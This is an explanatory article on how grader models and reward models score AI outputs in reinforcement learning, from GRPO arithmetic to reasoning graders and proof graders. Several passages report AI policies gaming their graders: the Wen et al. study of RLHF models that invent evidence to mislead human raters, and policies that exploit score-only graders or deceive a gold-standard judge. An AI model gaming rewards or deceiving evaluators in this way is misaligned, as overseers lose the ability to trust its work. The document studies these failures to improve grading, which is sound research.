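# Grader models and other substitutes for human judgement in AI training

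## What is a grader, and why are human judgements being replaced?

A grader is anything that assigns a score or a preference to an AI model's output during training. It can be a person, a line of code that compares two strings, a suite of software tests, or a second language model told to mark the first one's work. Graders matter because much of AI training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The model ends up doing more of whatever the grader rewards, even if its developers didn't mean to reward it.

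These scores for language models originally came from people, usually indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT and its early rivals, human raters compare outputs. Developers train a model to predict the raters' choices, then use that model to score outputs when training the language model. Developers have since added many other substitutes for human judgement, some of which do not imitate human raters.

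### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and the score the grader gives an output is called the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, introduced a common version of the training loop called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, such as a maths problem. The answers differ because the policy draws each word at random from a set of likely continuations. The grader scores every answer, and the algorithm compares each score with the average for that prompt. It then updates the policy to make above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

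An answer's standing relative to the others for the same prompt is its advantage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) computes it this way:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is the square root of 2, about 1.41.

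| Answer | Score | Distance from mean | Advantage | Score plus 2 | Distance from new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +1.41 | 10 | +2 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −1.41 | 6 | −2 |

Adding 2 to every score raises the mean from 6 to 8 but leaves each answer's distance from the mean, and so its advantage, unchanged. A grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount therefore does no harm here, but errors that favour one answer over the others do. Suppose answer C's confident tone earns it three undeserved points, raising its score from 6 to 9. The scores are now 8, 6, 9 and 4, with a mean of 6.75. C is 2.25 above the mean, while A, the best answer, is only 1.25 above it. The update pushes the model most strongly towards C, a mediocre answer, and away from B, which is just as good as C.

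Dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 6.1, 6, 6 and 5.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, a smaller spread yields larger advantages for the same difference in score. Random variation in a grader's scores for near-identical answers can therefore affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *OR Else* (2026) lists group size and the diversity of rewards among the factors that determine how informative the estimate is.

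Most versions of the loop also include a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before this training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence for each token (a word or a piece of one). If *x* is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy, the estimate is *x* − ln *x* − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 when the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write the token, and about 1.4 when it is ten times as likely. Developers add the penalty because graders are imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point can keep raising its score while the quality of its work falls.

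### From string matching to model judges

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers who train its models further on their own data, describes a range of graders. The simplest is a string check, which returns 1 if the output matches or contains a reference answer (a known correct or expert answer) and 0 otherwise. It suits questions whose answer is the name of a city, or yes or no. Text similarity measures score how closely the output's wording resembles the reference. A customer can also supply a Python function that runs any test they like on the output, within two minutes and without network access. Unit tests, which apply the same idea to software, are small programs that run a piece of code on a given input and compare the result with the expected one.

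At the other end, the grader is a prompted model. The customer writes instructions, such as a score of 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 for anything else, and a second language model returns a number along with the reasoning steps that led to it. Developers can also combine graders. In one of OpenAI's examples, the output contains a name and an email address. A similarity measure allows for a misspelt name, while a string check requires the exact address. The reward is the average of the two, so an answer with the wrong address cannot score above 0.5.

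OpenAI is retiring these services. It plans to shut down the graders used in evaluation on 30 November 2026, and its remaining fine-tuning customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. But these types of grader, and the trade-off among them, are not specific to OpenAI. A confident tone doesn't affect a string check, but a strict check marks "Paris, France" wrong when the answer key has "Paris". A similarity measure tolerates the extra word, but it also gives a high score to a paragraph that copies the reference and inserts a "not". A model can in principle avoid both problems, but its errors are harder to predict. Some developers train a model specifically for grading instead of only prompting one. It outputs either a bare number (a reward model) or an analysis followed by a verdict (a reasoning grader).

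OpenAI's grader types are all pointwise, meaning that they score one output on its own. A pairwise grader compares two outputs and picks the better one. People often find comparing two answers easier than giving one a mark out of ten, which is why RLHF usually starts from comparisons. But the training loop requires a number for each answer, so the preferences have to be converted into scores, for instance by counting how many of its rivals each answer beats.

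Human judgement is still used to check graders. OpenAI advises customers to have experts rank some answers and to verify that the model grader ranks them in the same order. The experts' ranking is the gold standard, the more trusted judgement against which the grader is measured. Comparing the two also exposes reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards through a flaw in the grading, because such a policy scores well with the grader but badly with the experts.

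### Where human judgement runs out

The most obvious obstacle to using human judgements is the number needed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge each answer to a reading-comprehension question and paid them between $1.50 and $3 per judgement. A modest training run might make 1,000 updates, each using 100 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. Judging those 1.6 million answers would take 80,000 hours and cost at least $2.4 million at those rates. The delay would be a bigger problem than the cost, since every update would have to wait for another 80 hours of human work.

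Harder tasks also require people with rarer skills. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) examined pay on microl, a task platform, and found that workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than workers on the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. The gap stayed large after a further adjustment for how long the tasks took, which suggests that the premium reflects scarce skills and not only extra effort. In law, the premium was concentrated in tasks involving statutory interpretation and novel precedent, and in medicine, in those involving patients with atypical symptoms.

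Sometimes even an expert can't judge a decision because the necessary facts aren't available yet. Mint's *Shield yourself* observes that whether a borrower was creditworthy, or a treatment worked, becomes clear only long after the decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists corporate strategy, macroeconomic policy and venture capital among the fields where this wait lasts years and makes checking prohibitively expensive. It warns that people will mistake short-term proxies for the long-term truth, which will make work in these fields easy to fake.

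For some tasks, nobody can say exactly what success would be. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes not knowing the goal from knowing it but struggling to tell whether the work met it, though people call both "fuzzy". *Good Benchmarks* (2026) offers a practical test for the first problem. Two experts each write a checking program from the task description, and if the description is clear, any answer that passes one program will pass the other. Much ordinary work would fail this test. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that goals shift during a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. A task can have many good answers and still be checkable, according to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), since a checker can accept all of them. The difficulty arises when nothing in the task itself settles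 which answers are acceptable, and adding more raters will not fix that because it only averages their disagreements.

The remaining problem is that an output can persuade people without being right. A cheap model that imitates human raters is a good remedy when human rating is merely slow and expensive. But if the raters are easy to fool, a faithful imitation of them will be too, and the training loop will run against it millions of times.

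### An experiment on persuaded raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether standard RLHF would produce that kind of persuasion without anyone intending it. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs for problems that had an average of 34 unit tests each. The policies had 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

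Three graders supplied the rewards in separate runs. Two were reward models, one trained on human verdicts about arguments of this kind and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. The third, used for programming, gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because human raters in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training, 250 questions per task, without telling them which model wrote each one. The raters had three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program, which they could run.

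| Task and training grader | Rise in human approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. A false positive here is a wrong output that the rater accepted as right. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote denser code that passed the raters' own tests. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the result.

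For a while other researchers cited this as a natural demonstration that human feedback teaches deception. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious flaws. The reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. During training the policy received only a short piece of it, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough to settle the question. About a third of the programming prompts were also truncated. When they repeated the run with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer policy but truncated the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern looks fragile as well as inflated. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific run or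 the programming training.

The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that they withheld the passage to mimic raters with no time to read it. The second point has some merit, because real raters do skip the source document. But when neither the policy nor the grader can know the answer, training can only improve how right the policy sounds. The human measurements still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They are decent evidence about what happens when a grader lacks the facts, but weak evidence about RLHF done competently. The criticism applies less to the programming result, since most of the prompts were intact, but the grader there was a pair of easy tests, with no human judgement.

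### When checking is easier than producing

One reason it can make sense to replace human judges is that marking an answer is often much easier than writing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and for many of these problems nobody knows a quick way to find the solution. For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for example, means doing the addition again.

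Preparation can make a task even easier to check relative to solving it. Marking a competition maths problem is trivial with an answer key, and a grader with a good set of tests doesn't have to read the code, so a grader much weaker than the policy can still be reliable. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei calls a task verifiable when everyone agrees on what is good, and when checks are fast, can run many at a time, track quality closely, and can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. "Proportional" is a figure of speech, since nobody has measured the relationship, but the list fairly describes what training requires.

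Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years. Similarly, showing that a program is safe means ruling out every attack, even though one working attack is enough to prove it unsafe. In general, proving that something holds in all cases requires an argument that covers all of them, whereas one example is enough to prove that something exists. Peer review seems easier than research partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Grading in a training loop is harder than peer review because the policy will keep producing any kind of error the grader misses.

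People disagree about whether research is easier to check than to do. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that checking is sometimes harder (it is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature), but argues that academic research, including AI alignment research, is easier to check than to do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research may produce arguments that humans cannot evaluate. These claims could both be correct, because checking alignment research could be much easier than doing it and still be too hard for the people who have to grade it.

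## How is a grader model trained to score answers?

Developers train a grader on judgements from people or a stronger model. The simplest kind of grader is a reward model, which outputs only a number. Developers usually build one from an ordinary language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score.

The training data usually consists of comparisons rather than scores. Each comparison has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. Getting scores from these choices requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model.

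### From comparisons to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey, give the loss that training tries to reduce:

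loss = −ln P(labelled winner beats labelled loser)

Suppose the model scores A at 2.1 and B at 1.0. This gap of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance that the rater chooses A. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. If the rater chose B, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Less expected labels produce larger corrections: the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.25 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.75 for a vote for B, which narrows it.

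When three in four raters prefer A, these forces balance at a gap of about 1.1. A score gap therefore reflects how consistently raters agree, which is not the same as how much better one answer is. A typo in an essay can produce a larger gap than a major difference in argument if every rater prefers the version without the typo but the raters are divided over the argument.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. This is harmless in GRPO, but it means a developer can't treat a score of 4 as a pass mark. Developers with right-or-wrong labels instead train the model as a classifier, and those with numerical ratings minimise the squared error.

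### Labels from an AI

The approach goes back to Christiano and colleagues (2017), who learned a reward function from pairwise comparisons. Researchers adapted it to language models from 2019 onwards, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Anthropic's constitutional AI replaced some of the human labellers with a language model that judged which of two answers better followed a list of principles written by people.

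Reinforcement learning that uses an AI's preferences in place of human ones is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues) describes it as a response to the cost of collecting human preferences. A Bradley–Terry reward model can learn from an AI's choices using the same mathematics as for a person's.

The grader will also learn the biases of the AI whose judgements it is trained on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, single out self-preference bias, where a model favours its own output, and position bias, where the order of the answers affects the choice. Developers can reduce position bias by asking for each comparison in both orders. This doesn't reduce self-preference bias, because the model can favour its own output in either position.

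### Training a grader to reason

A reward model has to reach its score in one pass through the text, with no room to count words or redo a calculation. A reasoning grader can write out those checks before it gives a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained such graders in two stages. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, which analysed about 164,000 answers and scored each from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce both the analyses and the scores, a process called distillation. They then used GRPO to reinforce whichever of the small models' own analyses ended in the right score, with this reward:

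reward = (M − (predicted score − true score)²) ÷ M

M is the largest possible squared error, which on a scale from 0 to 9 is 9² = 81. An output without a valid score gets −1. If the true score is 7 and the grader writes four analyses that end in 7, 6, 5 and 4, the results are:

| Predicted score | Squared error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.99 | +0.71 |
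| 5 | 4 | 0.95 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.89 | −1.57 |

The rewards differ only slightly, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which enlarges the differences. Because the error is squared, the update most strongly discourages the least accurate score and distinguishes only slightly between a score that is exactly right and one that is off by a point.

Most of the benefit came from distillation. The researchers report that reinforcement mainly improved formatting. After distillation alone, 5–10% of outputs ran on without stopping or were otherwise malformed, and reinforcement cut this to under 1%. Skipping distillation lowered an 8-billion-parameter grader's agreement with the gold standard from 89.3 to 86.0 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For a 4-billion-parameter grader, the drop was less than a point.

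Longer analyses helped too. The researchers distilled separate graders from the gold standard's short, medium and long analyses, and compared them with a larger model they had trained to output a score directly.

| Trained grader | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, short analyses | 43 | 79.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, medium analyses | 200 | 86.0 |
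| 8 billion parameters, long analyses | 982 | 89.3 |
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 0 | 87.8 |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers turned out to be a poor guide to how well a grader works in training. By this measure, reasoning seems to help little, since a bigger model that writes nothing before scoring does better than a smaller one that writes 200 tokens. But policies soon learned to exploit the graders that gave only a score. Policies trained against graders that wrote long analyses scored well with the gold standard, though they did so by deceiving it.

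The source of the answers a grader practises on also matters. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy they wanted to train on hard maths problems, and had gpt-oss-120b mark each answer right or wrong. They kept a balanced set of 18,774 examples and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter grader without distillation, giving it a reward of 1 for matching gpt-oss-120b's verdict and 0 otherwise. The grader's accuracy rose from 70% to 81%. Policies trained with its help averaged 43.4% on five maths competitions, against 41.9% with the same grader before training and 35.2% for the original policy. Graders that had practised on another model's answers improved just as visibly on their own test sets, but that improvement did not carry over to the policy. Training barely helped a grader the same size as the policy, raising its accuracy from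 56.6% to 56.9%.

A grader that scores each step of a solution can be trained on labels that don't come from a judge. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a policy finish a maths problem many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. If the share of correct final answers rises, the step was good, and if it falls, the step was probably a mistake. This works only for problems with a checkable final answer. Under one labelling rule, 70% of the steps counted as correct, so a grader trained to give verdicts could score well by nearly always answering "correct". The researchers had to discard examples until the two labels were equally common.

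Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, relied on reinforcement alone, with a more elaborate reward. Their grader reads two answers and scores each from 1 to 10. It earns 1 point for correct formatting and 2 for ranking the answers correctly (or loses 1.5 for ranking them wrongly). A further point goes to an exact match with the true scores, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the errors add up to no more than 2. Finally, a correct ranking earns 0.2 extra if the gap between the scores is at least as wide as the true gap. If the true scores are 8 and 5:

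| Predicted scores | Format | Ranking | Closeness | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 8 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The predictions of 8 and 4 and of 7 and 5 are equally far from the true scores, but the pair that exaggerates the difference receives a higher reward. The researchers intended this because they wanted decisive verdicts. On a test with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 75.1. A model of the same size that they fine-tuned on the verdicts without reinforcement learning reached 68.0, and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 reached 72.5. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human labels slightly more often, at 78.7% against JudgeLRM's 78.3%. Removing the closeness and confidence terms from the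 reward cut JudgeLRM's F1 to 70.4, and rewarding longer analyses cut it to 71.3. So length helps when a grader learns it from a stronger model's careful work, but rewarding length directly seems to produce padding.

### DeepSeek-GRM

Running a reward model again on the same answer is pointless because it gives the same score every time. A reasoning grader writes a different analysis on each run, so combining the verdicts from several runs can make grading more accurate. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a grader designed to be used this way. It also writes its own criteria, called principles, for each prompt.

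The researchers first tested whether principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 picked the better answer 59.1% of the time with no principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with principles filtered by the researchers. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. The filter kept only principles that had already led to the correct verdict, so the filtered results are closer to an upper limit than to a fair test. They did suggest that a grader could benefit from learning to write better principles.

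The finished system grades a set of answers as follows:

1. The grader reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, in random order.
2. It writes principles for judging this particular prompt, such as factual accuracy or keeping to a word limit.
3. It writes a critique of the answers in the light of those principles.
4. It gives every answer a score from 1 to 10.
5. The system runs steps 1 to 4 again, up to 32 times in all, with a new random order each time.
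6. A filter model rates the 32 analyses and keeps the best 16.
7. The system adds up each answer's scores from those 16.

Adding the scores from several analyses makes the result more fine-grained as well as steadier. A single analysis may give two answers 7 each, which leaves a tie. If three analyses give one answer 7, 8 and 6 and the other 7, 6 and 7, the totals of 21 and 20 break the tie.

Training again had two stages, but DeepSeek-GRM learned from its own correct analyses instead of a stronger model's. The researchers had the base model judge each training example several times. They discarded analyses that ranked the wrong answer highest, along with examples the model always got right, and fine-tuned it on the rest. For hard examples, they also tried including the correct choice in the prompt, but the model then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique. In the second stage, they applied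 GRPO, with a reward of +1 if the labelled best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

| Grader | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, no principles | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one analysis | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 analyses | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 analyses with filter | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% |

With a single analysis, DeepSeek-GRM beats the reward model by only 1.3 points, and the advantage disappears if it doesn't write principles. Voting adds 1.1 points. A larger gain, another 1.8 points, comes from the filter, a conventional reward model that reads an analysis and predicts whether its verdict is right.

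The averages don't show that the same-size reward model did better on questions with objectively correct answers. It scored 66.7%, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8%, or 63.2% with the filter. DeepSeek-GRM made up for this on other questions, such as a broad set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where it scored 69.0% and the reward model scored 57.9%. In a separate test on one benchmark, 32 analyses from the 27-billion-parameter grader did about as well as one from a 671-billion-parameter model. Developers can therefore improve accuracy either by using a larger grader or by running a small one more times.

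### Right verdicts for bad reasons

All of these rewards depend on the verdict and not on the reasoning behind it. This is fairly safe in maths, where an answer can be any number and bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. But a comparison between two answers has only two possible verdicts, so a guess earns the reward half the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often graders reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether a grader's critique of a comparison made the same main points as one written by human experts, and counted it as flawed if it didn't. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter grader trained on verdicts. These figures probably overstate the problem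 a little, since a grader can find a good reason that the experts missed.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a grader's reasons matter. A user wanted adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One answer ran over the limit and never named the product. The other kept to the limit and said so in a heading, and the experts preferred it. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same answer, but o3 cited the character counts and the missing name, while o3-mini cited the heading, the emoji and the layout. If o3-mini were the grader in a training run, a policy could earn the reward by adding the heading and ignoring the limit.

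To measure this, the researchers broke the experts' explanations into separate points and had each model list its five main reasons. Another model then paired each reason with at most one expert point. A model's rationale consistency is the share of expert points that its reasons matched. Even the best models matched only about 40%, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the better answer about equally often.

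Training a grader on verdicts alone makes the reasons it gives worse. Wang and colleagues saw this in their rationale-consistency experiments, and Chen and colleagues saw it while developing STEP-GRM, a grader that writes criteria, judges the answers on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. In the table, "Before" means before reinforcement learning.

| Experiment and measure | Before | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
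|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, general tasks | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| STEP-GRM, correct overall verdicts | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| STEP-GRM, criteria that match the experts' | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| STEP-GRM, correct verdicts on matched criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

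In the middle column of the STEP-GRM rows, overall verdicts improve while the judgements meant to support them get worse. This is probably because checking evidence takes effort and earns no extra reward. A grader that can pick the winner from an easily spotted clue gets the same reward if it chooses first and writes the justification afterwards.

### Rewarding the reasons

The obvious remedy is to reward the grader for good reasons as well as correct verdicts. In the rationale-consistency experiments, the reward is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is higher when the grader's list of reasons includes more of the experts' points and places them nearer the top. For each reason that matches an expert point, the calculation takes the share of reasons up to and including that position that match. It then adds these shares and divides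 the total by the number of expert points. If the experts made four points and the grader matches two of them, in positions 1 and 3 of its list, the second number is (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or 0.42. If the matches are in positions 4 and 5, it is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or 0.16.

The researchers multiply the two parts of the reward because, when they rewarded the reasons alone, the grader gave verdicts that contradicted its own analysis. Rewarding both parts raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter grader on two benchmarks from 76.8% with verdict-only training to 82.9%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter grader from 80.3% to 84.6%. A policy trained with the larger grader scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only version of that grader. On hard technical prompts the difference was only 2 points, within the margin of error.

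But expert explanations are expensive, and most preference datasets have none, so Wang and colleagues tried asking a language model to judge critiques directly. On 49 hand-checked cases, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique alone and 86% when it could compare the critique with an expert's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but the large gaps suggest that models recognise a sound critique much more reliably when they have a good one to compare it with.

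The RM-NLHF method gives the grader a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if its critique is similar enough to an expert's. For examples without an expert critique, a meta-grader predicts the bonus. The meta-grader is trained on the examples with expert critiques, and its training continues throughout the run because its accuracy declines as the grader's critiques change. Giving the bonus only on examples with expert critiques worked worse than giving no bonus, presumably because critiques of the same quality then received different rewards in different parts of the data.

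The 7-billion-parameter grader averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, against 61.6% without the bonus. (The researchers report 64.8% for the full method, but that doesn't match the seven scores they list.) The effect was larger when the grader was used to train a policy. Four AI judges preferred that policy's answers 52% of the time and those of a policy trained with a verdict-only grader 39% of the time; the rest were ties. The extra supervision lengthened each step of the grader's training by 26% at 7 billion parameters and 17% at 32 billion.

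STEP-GRM uses a large language model's analyses instead of expert critiques during training. To improve the grader's choice of criteria, the training gives a copy of the grader a good reference list and reinforces the parts of the grader's own output that become more likely when the list is included. To improve the judgement on each criterion, a small separate model, the probe, is given only the two answers and that criterion. The grader earns a reward for every criterion on which it agrees with the probe. Because the probe isn't given the overall verdict, a grader that picks a winner first and then favours it on every criterion loses reward wherever the probe disagrees.

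Removing either part lowered the score it was meant to protect. Without the probe, accuracy on individual criteria fell from 65.8% to 56.5%, and without the reference lists, the match with the experts' criteria fell from 35.3% to 28.8%. Final verdicts improved only modestly over verdict-only training, with the 4-billion-parameter grader's average on two standard benchmarks rising from 78.3% to 79.7%. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 81.5%, ahead of an 8-billion-parameter JudgeLRM at 78.3% but less than a percentage point ahead of a 27-billion-parameter reward model that writes no reasons.

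DeepSeek has applied a similar idea to mathematical proofs, with a meta-grader that penalises the grader for reporting errors that don't exist. For everyday preferences, there is good evidence that supervising a grader's reasons improves them. However, these methods check whether the written reasons resemble an expert's or agree with a probe, so a grader could in principle learn to write such reasons while choosing the winner by some other clue. The higher accuracy on final verdicts suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. The gains in the trained policies are harder to interpret, because other language models judged them and may have favoured the same features as the grader.

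### What grading costs

A reward model needs one pass over the prompt and answer, while a reasoning grader must also write its analysis one token at a time. Liu and colleagues collected published comparisons of the two in their survey. The smallest gap was about fivefold, with a reward model taking 18.7 seconds to score 1,000 samples and a reasoning grader taking 92.5 seconds. In another comparison, the reward model took under 0.1 seconds per task and the reasoning grader over 10 seconds. The largest gap was in output tokens, one against about 1,100, but this overstates the difference in total computation because both graders also have to read the answer.

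The modest training run described earlier had 1.6 million answers to grade. The survey's lowest figures imply that this would take a reward model about 8 hours and a reasoning grader about 41, compared with 80,000 for people. If the reasoning grader wrote a 982-token analysis of each answer, as long as the longest analyses in the Meta experiments with gpt-oss-120b as gold standard, it would write nearly 1.6 billion tokens. Writing 32 analyses of that length per answer, as in DeepSeek-GRM's voting, would raise the total to about 50 billion. Liu and colleagues at Meta set aside 32 processors to train the policy and another 32 just to run the reasoning grader.

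Pairwise grading takes *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons for *n* answers if every answer is compared with every other in both orders to cancel position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a scheme that takes only 2(*n* − 1) comparisons. It picks one answer at random as a pivot and compares each of the others only with that one, again in both orders.

| Answers per prompt | Scoring each alone | Comparing with a pivot | Comparing all pairs |
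|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 30 | 240 |
| 32 | 32 | 62 | 992 |

The Meta researchers who distilled gpt-oss-120b found that training with pairwise grading took about six times as long as with pointwise grading on the same hardware, so they cut their pairwise experiments short. The pivot scheme takes much less compute, but every reward then depends on comparison with one randomly chosen answer. In tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, more comparisons kept improving results on hard prompts, but on other tasks the benefit mostly levelled off at pairwise grading.

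Whether a reasoning grader is worth the extra computation depends partly on its size. In the RM-NLHF comparisons, reward models of about 8 billion parameters beat reasoning graders of similar size, but the best 32-billion-parameter reasoning grader beat a 70-billion-parameter reward model, 73.0% to 71.8%. Results from policy training favour reasoning more strongly. Whitehouse and colleagues raised their policy's maths average to 38.8% using a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning grader with no special training, while the best of three reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got it to 36.1%.

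Developers don't have to use the slower reasoning grader on every answer. The survey by Liu and colleagues suggests a cascade, in which a reward model filters or ranks most of the answers and a reasoning grader examines only those that are uncertain, important or near the top. If a fifth of the answers went on to the reasoning grader, the 1.6-million-answer run would take about 17 hours instead of 41, at the survey's lowest figures. The cascade is less reliable than using the reasoning grader on every answer, because a bad answer that the reward model confidently passes never reaches the grader that might have caught it.

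## How can a grader check work that has no answer key?

A grader can't use an answer key to mark a proof, because the question already states the conclusion. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with that claim, whether or not the argument works. The grader has to read the argument and check whether any step fails. Essays and research reports pose the same difficulty, but a proof is objectively valid or invalid, so researchers can measure how often a grader misjudges a proof.

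Training a model on final answers doesn't teach it to check work that has no answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained that way often write invalid proofs, and also accept invalid proofs with obvious logical flaws. For its own system, released in November 2025, DeepSeek first trained a proof grader and then used it to train a proof writer.

### Training the proof grader

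The researchers collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiad and team selection test problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

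The grader reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution. It lists any issues it finds and then predicts the expert's score. Its reward is:

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

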